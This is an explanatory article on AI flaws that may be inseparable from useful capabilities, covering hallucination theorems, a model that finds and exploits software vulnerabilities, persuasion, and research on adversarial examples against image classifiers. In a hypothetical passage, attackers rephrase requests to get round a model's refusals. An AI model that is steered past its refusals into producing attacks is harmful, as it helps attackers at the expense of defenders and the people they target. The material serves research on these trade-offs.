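# Model flaws inseparable from the capabilities that make models useful

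## What these failures are, and the terms needed to discuss them

A capability-intrinsic flaw is a failure that no known method can remove from an AI model without also removing some of the usefulness people want from it. A separable flaw is one that developers can remove without measurably reducing that usefulness. The distinction matters most for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The main candidates for capability-intrinsic flaws are false statements, skills that help attackers as well as defenders, and persuasiveness.

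A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test of DeepSeek-V3, then one of the best models that anyone could download. The prompt asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, but only if the model knew it. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn. The paper attributes hallucinations to the statistics of training.

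In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds security holes in widely used software, which lets the software's maintainers fix them. It also turns the holes into working attacks when a user directs it to. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this. According to the paper, the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised, and the improvements that made the model better at patching holes also made it better at exploiting them.

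The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, defines persuasion as influence that uses communication to change someone's beliefs, whether by rational argument, emotional appeal or appeal to authority. The definition does not require the new belief to be true, and a chatbot can use the same techniques to teach or to mislead. Suppose a student asks a chatbot why summers are warm. A good answer starts from what the student probably believes already (that the Earth is nearer the sun in summer), gives a fact that contradicts it (Australia has its winter in July), and answers the next objection before the student raises it. These techniques work just as well when another user asks the same chatbot for the most convincing case that a safe medicine is dangerous.

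### How a language model comes to be

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words "Adam Kalai was born on", it computes a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Software around the model uses those probabilities to pick one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of several paragraphs takes many hundreds of these rounds.

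The computation takes place in a neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights largely determine the network's output for a given input. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion such adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers in two main stages, without engineers choosing each one.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The network predicts a piece of text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text and shifts the weights slightly, so that the real continuation would have received a higher probability. This is repeated over billions or trillions of examples and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Knowing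 grammar, the chemical elements and programming helps to predict text, so a network that gets better at prediction comes to reflect a good deal of each, even though nobody explicitly teaches it these subjects.

Pretraining produces a base model, which can be relied on to continue text and little else. If it receives a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, because questions often come in lists.

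Post-training, the second stage, turns the base model into an assistant with chosen behaviour. Developers show it examples of the responses they want and adjust the weights to make such responses more likely (supervised fine-tuning). They also let it produce responses and reward the better ones, as judged by people or by a program that checks, for instance, whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs. A model's politeness, willingness to decline dangerous requests and readiness to admit ignorance, so far as it has them, come largely from this stage. Kalai and colleagues note that developers often aim to reduce hallucinations in post-training.

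The public usually uses systems, which combine one or more models with other components. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, web access and filters that can block harmful requests or replies. Other components can therefore catch a model's failure before it reaches the user.

This is why a fault in a language model differs in kind from a fault in ordinary software. One of the bugs that Claude Mythos Preview found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. A fault like that is in a specific place in the source code, the human-readable instructions that define how a program works, so programmers can find the faulty passage and rewrite it. OpenBSD's developers have since patched the bug.

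DeepSeek-V3's invented birthdays come from the combined effect of a vast number of weights, many of which also contribute to good answers. The model does have source code, but the code mostly describes how to multiply and add the weights. The same code runs when the date is right, so the error cannot be traced to a particular line. Researchers still understand the inner workings of such models poorly, so they generally cannot point to the weights responsible either.

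A flaw may be correctable even if nobody can locate it in the model. Developers routinely change the behaviour of base models by further training, without knowing which weights do what. They can also change the pretraining text or put a filter around the finished model. But further training acts on the whole network, so a developer who trains one behaviour away has to test afterwards what else has changed, whereas a programmer who corrects one line of code can often see in advance what the correction will affect.

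### Capability and propensity

A model's capabilities are what it does when the prompt, the tools and the incentives in training all favour success. Its propensities are what it tends to do in ordinary use. The two can easily differ, as when a model is able to write a cruel letter but hardly ever writes one.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. They start from a formula that psychologists use to score exams. Let θ stand for the capability of the person or model, b for the difficulty of the task, and a for how sharply the chance of success rises around that difficulty. Then

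P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

When a model's capability θ equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is one half. That chance always rises as θ grows, so greater capability never makes the model more likely to fail the task.

A propensity works differently, since one can have too much of it as well as too little. Romero-Alvarado and his co-authors illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average the options are worth $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious chooser takes the first and a reckless one the last, and both do worse than someone in between. So the formula for propensities has a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

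P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

θ is the strength of the tendency, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 in the middle of the band. (The full version also makes the slope, a, steeper when the band is narrow.) As the upper limit goes to infinity, the last factor and A both become 1, which gives the exam formula again, so capability is the special case with no upper limit.

That holds for success at any task, including breaking into a hospital's network. The curve rises in the same way, and the formula has no term for whether success is desirable.

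One of the four propensities in the paper is ultracrepidarianism, an old word for the tendency to pronounce on matters one does not know about. Prudence is at the other end of the scale. This scale fits the birthday case closely, because a model can be so ultracrepidarian that it gives dates it has no basis for, or so prudent that it withholds dates it would have got right.

European regulators classify the cases in a similar way. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on the most advanced models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; GPAI means general-purpose AI), has separate lists of capabilities and propensities that can create large-scale risks. The capabilities include offensive cyber skills and the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive, and the propensities include the tendency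 to hallucinate. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, uses hallucination as its example of a propensity when it explains the code.

The distinction between capabilities and propensities is useful, but the two categories overlap somewhat. Persuasion appears on both lists, because the propensities include a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, with manipulation and deception as the examples. Hallucination also involves both. DeepSeek-V3 lacked the capability to produce the right date, but its tendency to answer anyway led it to give a wrong one. One could treat the failure by filling the gap in capability or by changing the tendency, and there is no reason to expect both fixes to involve the same trade-offs.

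Testers also can observe only a model's behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows two terms from linguistics to describe this difficulty. Competence is the underlying capacity, and performance is how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. The paper's example is a test of whether a model can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. A base model may be unable to reply in the required format, yet the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may show the competence. A poor score is therefore weak evidence that a capability is missing. The European code uses the term model elicitation for the technical work of drawing out as much of a model's ability as possible before measuring it. This matters when somebody claims to have removed a dangerous skill, since a model that no longer displays the skill may still have it.

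### Hazard, risk and defect

Safety engineers distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech. The International Electrotechnical Commission defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, with examples including electric shock, cutting and drowning hazards. The *risk* entry (2013) in Electropedia, the commission's online vocabulary, defines a risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The vocabulary also includes a warning that French uses *risque* for both hazard and risk.

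Every working mains socket carries a shock hazard, because the voltage that boils the kettle can also kill. The risk from a particular socket depends on how likely someone is to touch a live part and how badly the shock would hurt them. Shutters over the holes lower the risk but leave the hazard unchanged. A cracked faceplate, by contrast, is a departure from the maker's design, and replacing it fixes the fault without affecting the electricity supply.

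A defect, in the ordinary sense, is a departure from what a product was meant to be or could reasonably have been made to be. Lawyers also use several narrower definitions. The cracked faceplate is a defect, but the shock hazard is not, because a socket without it could not supply power. The 2021 risk lexicon of the British Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) quotes an EU guideline that describes a hazard as an "intrinsic property" of the product. This sense suits language models best, because a model's ability to attack software is present in its weights whether or not anyone is using it.

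The size of the risk depends on the model, but also on who has access to it, which tools it can operate, how closely people supervise it and how well possible targets defend themselves. The European code groups several of these conditions as affordances, in a third list alongside capabilities and propensities. The severity of the same flaw also depends on where the model is used. Getting a computer scientist's birthday wrong hurts nobody, but the same tendency in a model that answers questions about drug doses could hurt someone badly.

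"Defect" is the hardest of the three words to apply to a model. A similar term is "malfunction", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. The birthday answers fit this definition because the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it, and the report discusses fabricated information under malfunctions. It discusses cyberattacks and manipulation under malicious use instead. When a user asks for an attack and gets one, the system has operated as intended, at least by the user.

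The developer's intention is less clear. Anthropic wanted a model that was good with code, and skill at attack came with that. Whether this counts as a departure from what the model "could reasonably have been made to be" depends on whether anyone could have built a model with the coding ability but not the skill at attack, and on what they would have had to give up to do so.

### Two questions

We first need to establish when removing a flaw makes a model less useful, and by how much. The answer may differ from case to case. A model that stays silent whenever it is unsure might withhold many correct answers. A model that doesn't know how attacks work might be bad at fixing the weaknesses they exploit, and one that can't change anybody's mind might explain things badly. These are guesses until somebody measures the effects. Methods also improve, and each measurement applies only to the method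 tested. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which also contains the three lists, expresses hope for methods precise enough to reduce a risk while keeping the benefit. Its example is a model that gives less help with biological weapons but still as much as it should with medicine. The chapter acknowledges that such precision takes more technical effort than a blunter approach.

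OPSS allows "harm" to include the failure to deliver a benefit. On that reading, a developer who makes a model safer by making it worse at medicine has reduced some harms but added another, and would need to show that total harm fell.

The other question is whether "defect" is the right word for a flaw that cannot be removed without making the model much less useful. People who call something a defect generally expect the maker to fix it, and may hold the maker at fault for selling it unfixed. People who call it a hazard expect guards, warnings and limits on access, and then judge whether they can accept the remaining risk. According to OPSS, that judgement usually depends on the benefits that come with the risk and on how well controlled the risk seems. One product can have both a hazard that nobody knows how to remove and a defect, such as a badly built guard around that hazard.

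## What it means for a flaw to be inseparable from a capability

The word "inseparable" covers three different claims, and evidence for one of them often has little bearing on the others.

A flaw is inseparable *by proof* if a theorem shows that every model meeting certain conditions must have it. Suppose an edible mushroom and a poisonous one are equally common and look identical in photographs. A program that identifies them from photographs alone will get about half wrong, no matter how large it is or how long its makers train it. Such a theorem covers even methods nobody has invented yet, which no experiment can do. But it applies only when its conditions hold, so a program that could also smell the mushrooms might do better. Kalai and colleagues proved a lower limit of this type on the errors of base models.

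A flaw is inseparable *by mechanism* if the same part of what a model has learned produces both the flaw and the capability. Suppose a model recognises boats partly by the water around them. This makes the model more accurate, but it also leads the model to call a car in a flooded street a boat. If the developers make the model rely less on water, it gets the car right but misses some boats. Another model might recognise boats by their hulls and not have this problem. The flaw and the capability are linked only in one model, or under one way of training models, and a better way of training could separate them.

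A flaw is inseparable *by use* if the same output helps one person and harms another. A nurse and a poisoner can both ask how much of a drug is fatal, and the correct answer is the same for both. Training cannot make that answer useful to the nurse but useless to the poisoner. The two cases differ in who is asking and why, so a developer who wants to treat them differently needs information from outside the model.

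A flaw can be inseparable from a capability in more than one way. Skill at attacking software may draw on the same knowledge as skill at repairing it, which would tie the two by mechanism. A company testing its own defences may also ask for exactly the attack that a criminal wants, and this second tie would remain even if someone separated the knowledge needed for attack from the knowledge needed for repair.

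### The trade-off curve and the exchange rate

Most practical disputes are about how much usefulness a developer must give up. Let U(m) be the usefulness of a model m and H(m) the harm it does, each on some agreed scale, and let M be the set of models that developers can build with known methods. The trade-off curve gives the least harm attainable at each level of usefulness u:

H*(u) = the smallest H(m) among models m in M with U(m) ≥ u.

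The curve never falls as u rises, because fewer models meet a stricter demand for usefulness. It always reaches zero harm somewhere, because a developer can switch the model off. If the flaw is separable, the curve reaches zero, or close to it, with no measurable loss of usefulness.

The exchange rate of an intervention is the usefulness it costs per unit of harm it removes:

exchange rate = (U before − U after) / (H before − H after).

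Suppose a coding model solves 80 of 100 ordinary programming tasks and carries out 40 of 100 test attacks. If its developer trains it to refuse requests for attacks, it solves 79 tasks and carries out 20 attacks. It loses one task for 20 attacks removed, an exchange rate of 0.05 tasks per attack. If the developer instead retrains the model from scratch without any text about computer security, it solves 64 tasks and carries out 8 attacks. It loses 16 tasks for 32 attacks removed, a rate of 0.5, which is ten times as high.

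The average doesn't show how the tradeoff changes from one step to the next, though. A developer who already has the refusing model and moves to the rebuilt one gives up 15 more tasks to stop 12 more attacks, or 1.25 tasks per attack. In this example, half of the harm can be removed with almost no loss of tasks, but removing most of the rest means losing many more, so whether the flaw is separable has no yes-or-no answer.

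These numbers depend on which methods have been tried, which tasks are counted and which attacks are tested. If somebody later finds a method that leaves 78 tasks and 8 attacks, the rebuilt model is no longer on the curve, and removing 32 attacks means losing 2 tasks instead of 16. If 14 of the 16 lost tasks were about security, a firm that makes web pages will hardly notice the loss, but a security firm may have no reason left to buy the model. And if attackers can rephrase their requests and get the refusing model to carry out 35 attacks instead of 20, that intervention removed only 5 attacks, and its true rate is 0.2.

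So a claim that a flaw is inseparable from a capability is incomplete unless it specifies a set of methods, a measure of usefulness and a date. A proof doesn't need the methods or the date, but it still needs the measure, and it holds only under its own conditions.

### The dispute over adversarial examples

Image recognition researchers have argued for years about a flaw of this kind, vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The usual rule lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range, a change people mostly don't notice. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures that a classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of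 defences, lists an undefended classifier with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

The main defence is adversarial training. At each step the training program first searches for the alteration that confuses the classifier most, then trains the classifier on the altered picture. This works to a degree, but it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the loss may be unavoidable, and proved it for an imaginary task. The task has two possible answers, +1 and −1. Each case has one strong clue, which points to the right answer with probability p, and a large number d of weak clues. Each weak clue is a random number from a bell curve with a spread of 1, centred on η when the answer is +1 and on −η when it is −1. Since η is tiny, a single weak clue is almost useless. But the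 average of all d weak clues has a spread of only 1/√d, so it gives the right answer more than 99% of the time if η is at least 3/√d, which is 0.03 for 10,000 weak clues.

An attacker who can shift every clue by 2η, which is 0.06 here, can make the weak clues look exactly as they would if the other answer were right. The strong clue is a full +1 or −1, so a shift that small cannot reverse it. Under these conditions, a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

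δ · p/(1 − p).

If p is 0.95, the strong clue is wrong in 50 of every 1,000 cases. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 10 mistakes, so it must follow the weak clues against the strong one in at least 40 of those 50 cases. After the attack, the other 950 cases look like those 50, with the strong clue pointing one way and the weak clues the other. The classifier follows the weak clues in at least four-fifths of the 950, where the weak clues are now wrong, so it gets at most 190 of the 1,000 cases right, or 19%. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76% under attack, and one that uses only the strong clue gets 95% with or without an attack. More training data would not help, because the conflict between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack is in the task itself.

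This is a proof of inseparability. A year later, many of the same researchers argued for inseparability by describing a mechanism. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that ordinary pictures contain patterns that people cannot see but that help to identify the object. A classifier trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that helps, and an attacker can reverse the fragile ones.

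Ilyas and colleagues altered each picture in a training set slightly, so that an ordinary classifier mistook it for a randomly chosen class, and then labelled it as that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", for example, though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing. They acknowledge that some visible clues may have leaked into this version. In a stricter version, they gave every picture in a class the same new label, so that every dog became a cat and the visible clues consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A classifier trained on these pictures still got 43.7% right.

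That is strong evidence that the patterns an attacker manipulates also contribute to accuracy. It doesn't prove that a robust classifier must be less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a very similar task in which ordinary training produces a fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust one exists.

The mechanism is also in dispute. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that networks are vulnerable because they pack more features into a layer than it has neurons, so features share neurons and interfere with each other. The interference is normally small, but an attacker can activate many interfering features at once. In toy networks that packed 100 features into 20 units, more packing made the network easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the packing. In a real image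 network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and only by an indirect measure, because nobody has a way to control the packing directly. If they are right, making a network more robust reduces its accuracy because the network then has room for fewer features.

### The reply, and its limits

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, challenged the theorem's conditions by measuring how far apart pictures of different classes are. In CIFAR-10, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, any two training pictures from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, while the attacker may change a value by only 0.031. They also found gaps comfortably larger than the attacker's limit in three other collections, apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures.

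With gaps like these, a classifier can provably be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Suppose any two pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each picture to the class that contains the nearest possible picture. If an attacker moves a dog picture by less than r, it is still less than r from a possible dog picture and more than r from every possible picture from another class, so the classifier still calls it a dog. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't apply to such data, because in their imaginary task the two classes overlap and the attacker can move a clue by the whole distance between the class averages.

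Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off came from the training methods, and they had some direct evidence. On photographs of house numbers, they added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, to an existing defence. This raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Because both improved, the defence without dropout could not have been on the trade-off curve.

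I would give the proof less weight than its conclusion suggests, because the perfect classifier requires knowledge of every possible picture of a dog, and no training set contains them all.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for a training set of any given size, there are families of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and a perfectly accurate one is easy to learn, yet every learning method averages less than 51% robust accuracy, barely better than a coin toss. A robust classifier can therefore exist even when no one can learn it from the data they have. These tasks are artificial too, so the theorem doesn't show that the same is true for photographs.

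### Where robust accuracy stands

The measured loss of clean accuracy from defending a classifier has fallen a long way on CIFAR-10. On RobustBench, a well-known 2018 defence by Madry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The best entry in April 2026 had 93.68% and 73.71%. Compared with the undefended classifier's clean accuracy of 94.78%, the 2018 defence lost about 0.17 points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy, and the newer one lost about 0.015.

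That comparison favors the newer model, which is much larger and was trained on 300 million extra synthetic pictures. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%. Against that baseline, and assuming that they too have no robustness, the rates are 0.28 and 0.08, so the rate fell by a factor of three or four instead of twelve. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with several such baselines. On CIFAR-10, under the usual attack, the average loss was 12.0 points against the best ordinary model but 7.6 against a model of the same or a similar design.

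The trade-off is worse on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, Bunzel found an average loss of 17.5 points compared with similar designs, and the top entry on RobustBench in April 2026 had a clean accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%. In October 2026, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still described the trade-off as hard to handle. Vulnerability to adversarial examples therefore remains a capability-intrinsic flaw by the definition used here, although Yang and colleagues may well be right that nothing in the images themselves makes it unavoidable.

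Clean accuracy is also open to challenge as a measure. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) points out that a model can score well by using clues that work on one fixed collection of pictures but fail elsewhere. In a test with many flooded streets, the model that relies on water to recognise boats would lose its advantage, and robustness would appear to reduce accuracy less.

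Robust accuracy is itself a flawed measure, because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who built the leading CIFAR-10 model, predicted that larger networks and more data would take current methods to a ceiling near 90%. They calculated that reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. But in their small study, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked pictures, and roughly one picture in ten had been changed this much. A classifier could score 100% only by giving those pictures labels that no longer matched what people saw.

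## Why training on text produces false statements

The main theorem about hallucination works by turning a language model into a classifier, even though a model that writes text might be expected to fail for different reasons than one that labels images. Like the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues on adversarial examples, it is a proof of inseparability. It ties false statements to calibration, a property of well-trained base models. Its practical importance depends on whether anyone needs the finished assistant to stay calibrated.

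### Predicting text and stating facts

A language model can use the same probabilities to predict what somebody else is about to write, as a phone keyboard does, or to write text of its own. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, illustrate the difference with an invented sentence about a woman called Alexa Wilkins who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. A keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well, because people often write such things, but a chatbot that makes up the whole sentence has almost certainly written something false, because most combinations of person, food, place and day never happened.

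Pretraining rewards the model only for prediction, and good predictors tend to be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. This is a modest standard. A forecaster who gives the yearly average every day also meets it, though her forecasts are useless.

Kalai and Vempala extend the idea to statements that a model generates. If the model is calibrated, the statements that it produces with a probability of about z each also have an average frequency of about z in ordinary text. They apply this test to whole statements because calibration on single words means little. Old models that predicted each word from only the previous two were calibrated word by word but mostly wrote gibberish.

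### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. One example is what Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch. A model can learn the rule for comparing numbers, so the fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is not arbitrary. For arbitrary facts, the model depends on its training text, so we need to know how many of these facts are missing from it.

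Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 10 of them are of species that appear on her list only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is 10 in 100. The reasoning is to treat each sighting in turn as if it were the next one, and check whether its species is new compared with the other 99. It is new only if the species appears nowhere else on the list, which is true of 10 of the 100 sightings.

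Kalai and Vempala use the same estimate for facts. With n training documents, and with a probability of at least 99%, their simplest bound is

hallucination rate ≥ (facts seen exactly once)/n − miscalibration − 300 · (number of facts)/(number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n.

The last two terms are usually small. Possible false statements about what people ate for lunch vastly outnumber true ones, and 7/√n is 0.007 for a million documents. That leaves the share of facts seen once, minus the model's miscalibration.

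The bound follows from calibration. If 20% of the statements in ordinary text are new relative to the training data, a calibrated model must assign about 20% of its probability to statements absent from that data. Nearly all such statements are false, and the model can't distinguish the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no false statements and that each document contains at most one statement of the relevant type. Real data is messier, which is unlikely to make the model more truthful. The most important assumption is that no unseen statement is much more likely than the others. If many people eat the same lunch every day, for example, the model can learn their habits and guess well, which weakens the bound.

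The weaker form of this assumption is that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026), a later analysis of these bounds, shows that this is not enough for a large corpus, because the allowance for error grows with the number of documents until the theorem guarantees nothing. The bound above avoids this problem by using a stronger form, in which every unseen statement also has the same expected frequency in text. That is plausible for what strangers had for lunch, but less plausible for subjects in which a well-read person could make a good guess.

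The theorem has different consequences for different kinds of fact. If half of all posts about lunches appear once, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it reports. Few titles of books and articles appear only once, because authors' web pages, indexes and other articles repeat them. Yet invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations. In one case, lawyers were fined $5,000 for submitting research that cited court cases a model had made up. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason why a model must invent references, and they suggest that the network may lack the capacity to store every title along with everything else. If so, a better network or a database of titles could remove this kind of error. The proof gives no reason to consider it inseparable from the capabilities that make models useful.

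Some information appears only once in training text, because developers work to remove duplicates and because many documents, such as the minutes of public meetings, contain information that nobody repeats.

### Turning a writer into a judge

Kalai and colleagues (2025) generalise the argument to errors of every kind. They divide a set of plausible strings (pieces of text) into a set V of valid strings and a set E of errors, which contain |V| and |E| strings respectively. The training text contains only valid strings, but the base model also generates errors. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to strings in E.

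Now suppose the model takes an exam in which it has to judge whether strings are valid. Half the time, the examiner picks a string from the training distribution, and the right answer is "valid". The other half of the time, the examiner picks an error at random, with every error equally likely, and the right answer is "invalid". Kalai and colleagues call this the Is-It-Valid problem. Any language model can take the exam, because its probabilities supply the answers: a string counts as "valid" if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|. Let err_iiv be the share of questions that it gets wrong. Then

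err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

If the last two terms are negligible, a model that misjudges 10% of the strings in the exam must make errors at least 20% of the time when it writes.

The term |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The term δ measures one narrow kind of miscalibration. Let A be the set of strings to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Then δ is the difference between the total probability of A under the model and under the training distribution.

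The proof counts the two kinds of wrong exam answer separately. In the first kind, the model classifies an error as valid. The examiner picks that error with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as high. Mistakes of this kind therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The other kind of mistake is to classify a valid string as invalid. Suppose such strings make up a share q of the training distribution. They add q/2 to err_iiv, because the examiner uses that distribution half the time. By the definition of δ, the model must give strings below the threshold a total probability of at least q − δ. At most |V|/|E| of this can go to valid strings, since there are |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least q − δ − |V|/|E|, goes to errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

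Pretraining tends to make δ small. Training works by reducing the loss, which is the average of −log(probability) that the model assigns to the training text. If we multiply the probabilities of all the strings in A by a factor s, then rescale so that the total is 1 again, the slope of the loss at s = 1 is the model's total probability for A minus the training distribution's. The size of this slope is δ. If δ is not zero, a slight change in s would lower the loss, so training could still improve the model if the network is flexible enough to make that adjustment, as large ones probably are.

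OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, but this match worsened after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards. Kalai and Vempala point out that calibration on an exam differs from the calibration in their theorem, which concerns generated statements. Calibration of generated statements is much harder to measure because one fact can be worded in so many ways.

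### The birthday example

Birthdays are almost purely arbitrary facts. Einstein's appears many times in training text, but other people's may appear only in an obituary. Suppose a text contains a billion statements of people's birthdays, all in the same format, and 20% of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of the birthdays that come up next will be missing from the text.

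Kalai and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for this situation. With N training examples, of which a share sr are facts seen exactly once, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points. With a billion training examples, the third term is also about 0.5 points, and a calibrated base model must give a wrong date at least about 19% of the time. With a million examples, the third term is almost 12 points and the minimum falls below 8%. With 100,000, there is no guaranteed minimum. The 20% is illustrative, and the real share could be higher or lower.

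This result uses the facts that appear once in the training text only to estimate how many facts are missing from it, and does not imply that models get the facts they have seen once wrong. Kalai and colleagues also describe a model that memorises every birthday in its training text, including those that appear once, and picks a date at random for everyone else. This model is calibrated, and all of its errors are about people missing from the text. Its error rate is just under 20%, so the lower limit of 19% is nearly the highest that anyone could prove.

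The memorising model could avoid these errors by outputting "I don't know". But a calibrated model does so only as often as such admissions appear in its training text. That text contains many confident statements about birthdays and few admissions of ignorance, because people who don't know a date usually don't write about it.

This also explains how a model can state something false while its probabilities reflect its uncertainty. If it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, the probabilities show that it has no information about which is right, but software that picks one date still outputs a definite answer. DeepSeek-V3's three different answers to the same question look like the result of such a spread, although the theorem does not strictly apply to that model because it had been through post-training. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers detected hallucinations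 from a model's probabilities or internal workings. They see no conflict between these findings and their theorem, since even an ideal text predictor would hallucinate.

### Errors that a better model would not make

The Is-It-Valid theorem also covers errors not caused by missing facts. A model that uses only the previous two words cannot complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" correctly, because those two words are "out of" in both sentences. If the choice is between "her mind" and "his mind", and both sentences are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. This limit is also proven, but it stopped mattering once researchers built models that use the whole sentence.

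Kalai and colleagues explain mistakes in counting letters in a similar way. Models receive text in chunks, and "DEEPSEEK" might be split into D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the individual letters hard to identify. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and counts reliably. Kalai and colleagues conclude that R1 is a better model for the task than DeepSeek-V3.

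Other errors come from falsehoods in the training text, or from questions unlike anything in it. Still others come from problems too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message without the key. So a high error rate by itself is weak evidence of a flaw inseparable from the model's capabilities. A better network does not help with arbitrary facts, because the information was never in the text. The developer has to supply it from elsewhere or get the model to answer "I don't know."

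### How a model can escape the bound

Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates. It answers questions from a stored list, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the program is badly calibrated.

The same is true of a model that recites the birthdays in its training text and declines to answer about anyone else. In the example with 20% of facts seen once, all of this model's answers are above the threshold, but those answers account for about 80% of the training distribution. So δ is about 20%, which cancels the share of facts seen once and reduces the bound to zero. A model that always says "I don't know" avoids the bound in the same way, but is much less useful.

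For this reason, Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. In a summary on OpenAI's website, they say that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when it is unsure. They also say that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. These statements are compatible because an abstention is neither a correct answer nor an error.

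Post-training can make a model less calibrated in the theorem's sense, and most users would not mind. Someone who asks for a birthday gains nothing from a model that reproduces the frequencies of dates in its training text. The proof therefore links false statements to good prediction of text. Whether it also links them to the usefulness people want from an assistant depends on how many correct answers and how much breadth the model loses by abstaining.

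Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after post-training largely because tests give no credit for "I don't know". They also published *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* in *Nature* in 2026.

### The argument from computability

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the much stronger claim that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its design, training text or prompts. Their argument comes from the theory of what computers can and cannot compute, and does not involve calibration or facts seen once.

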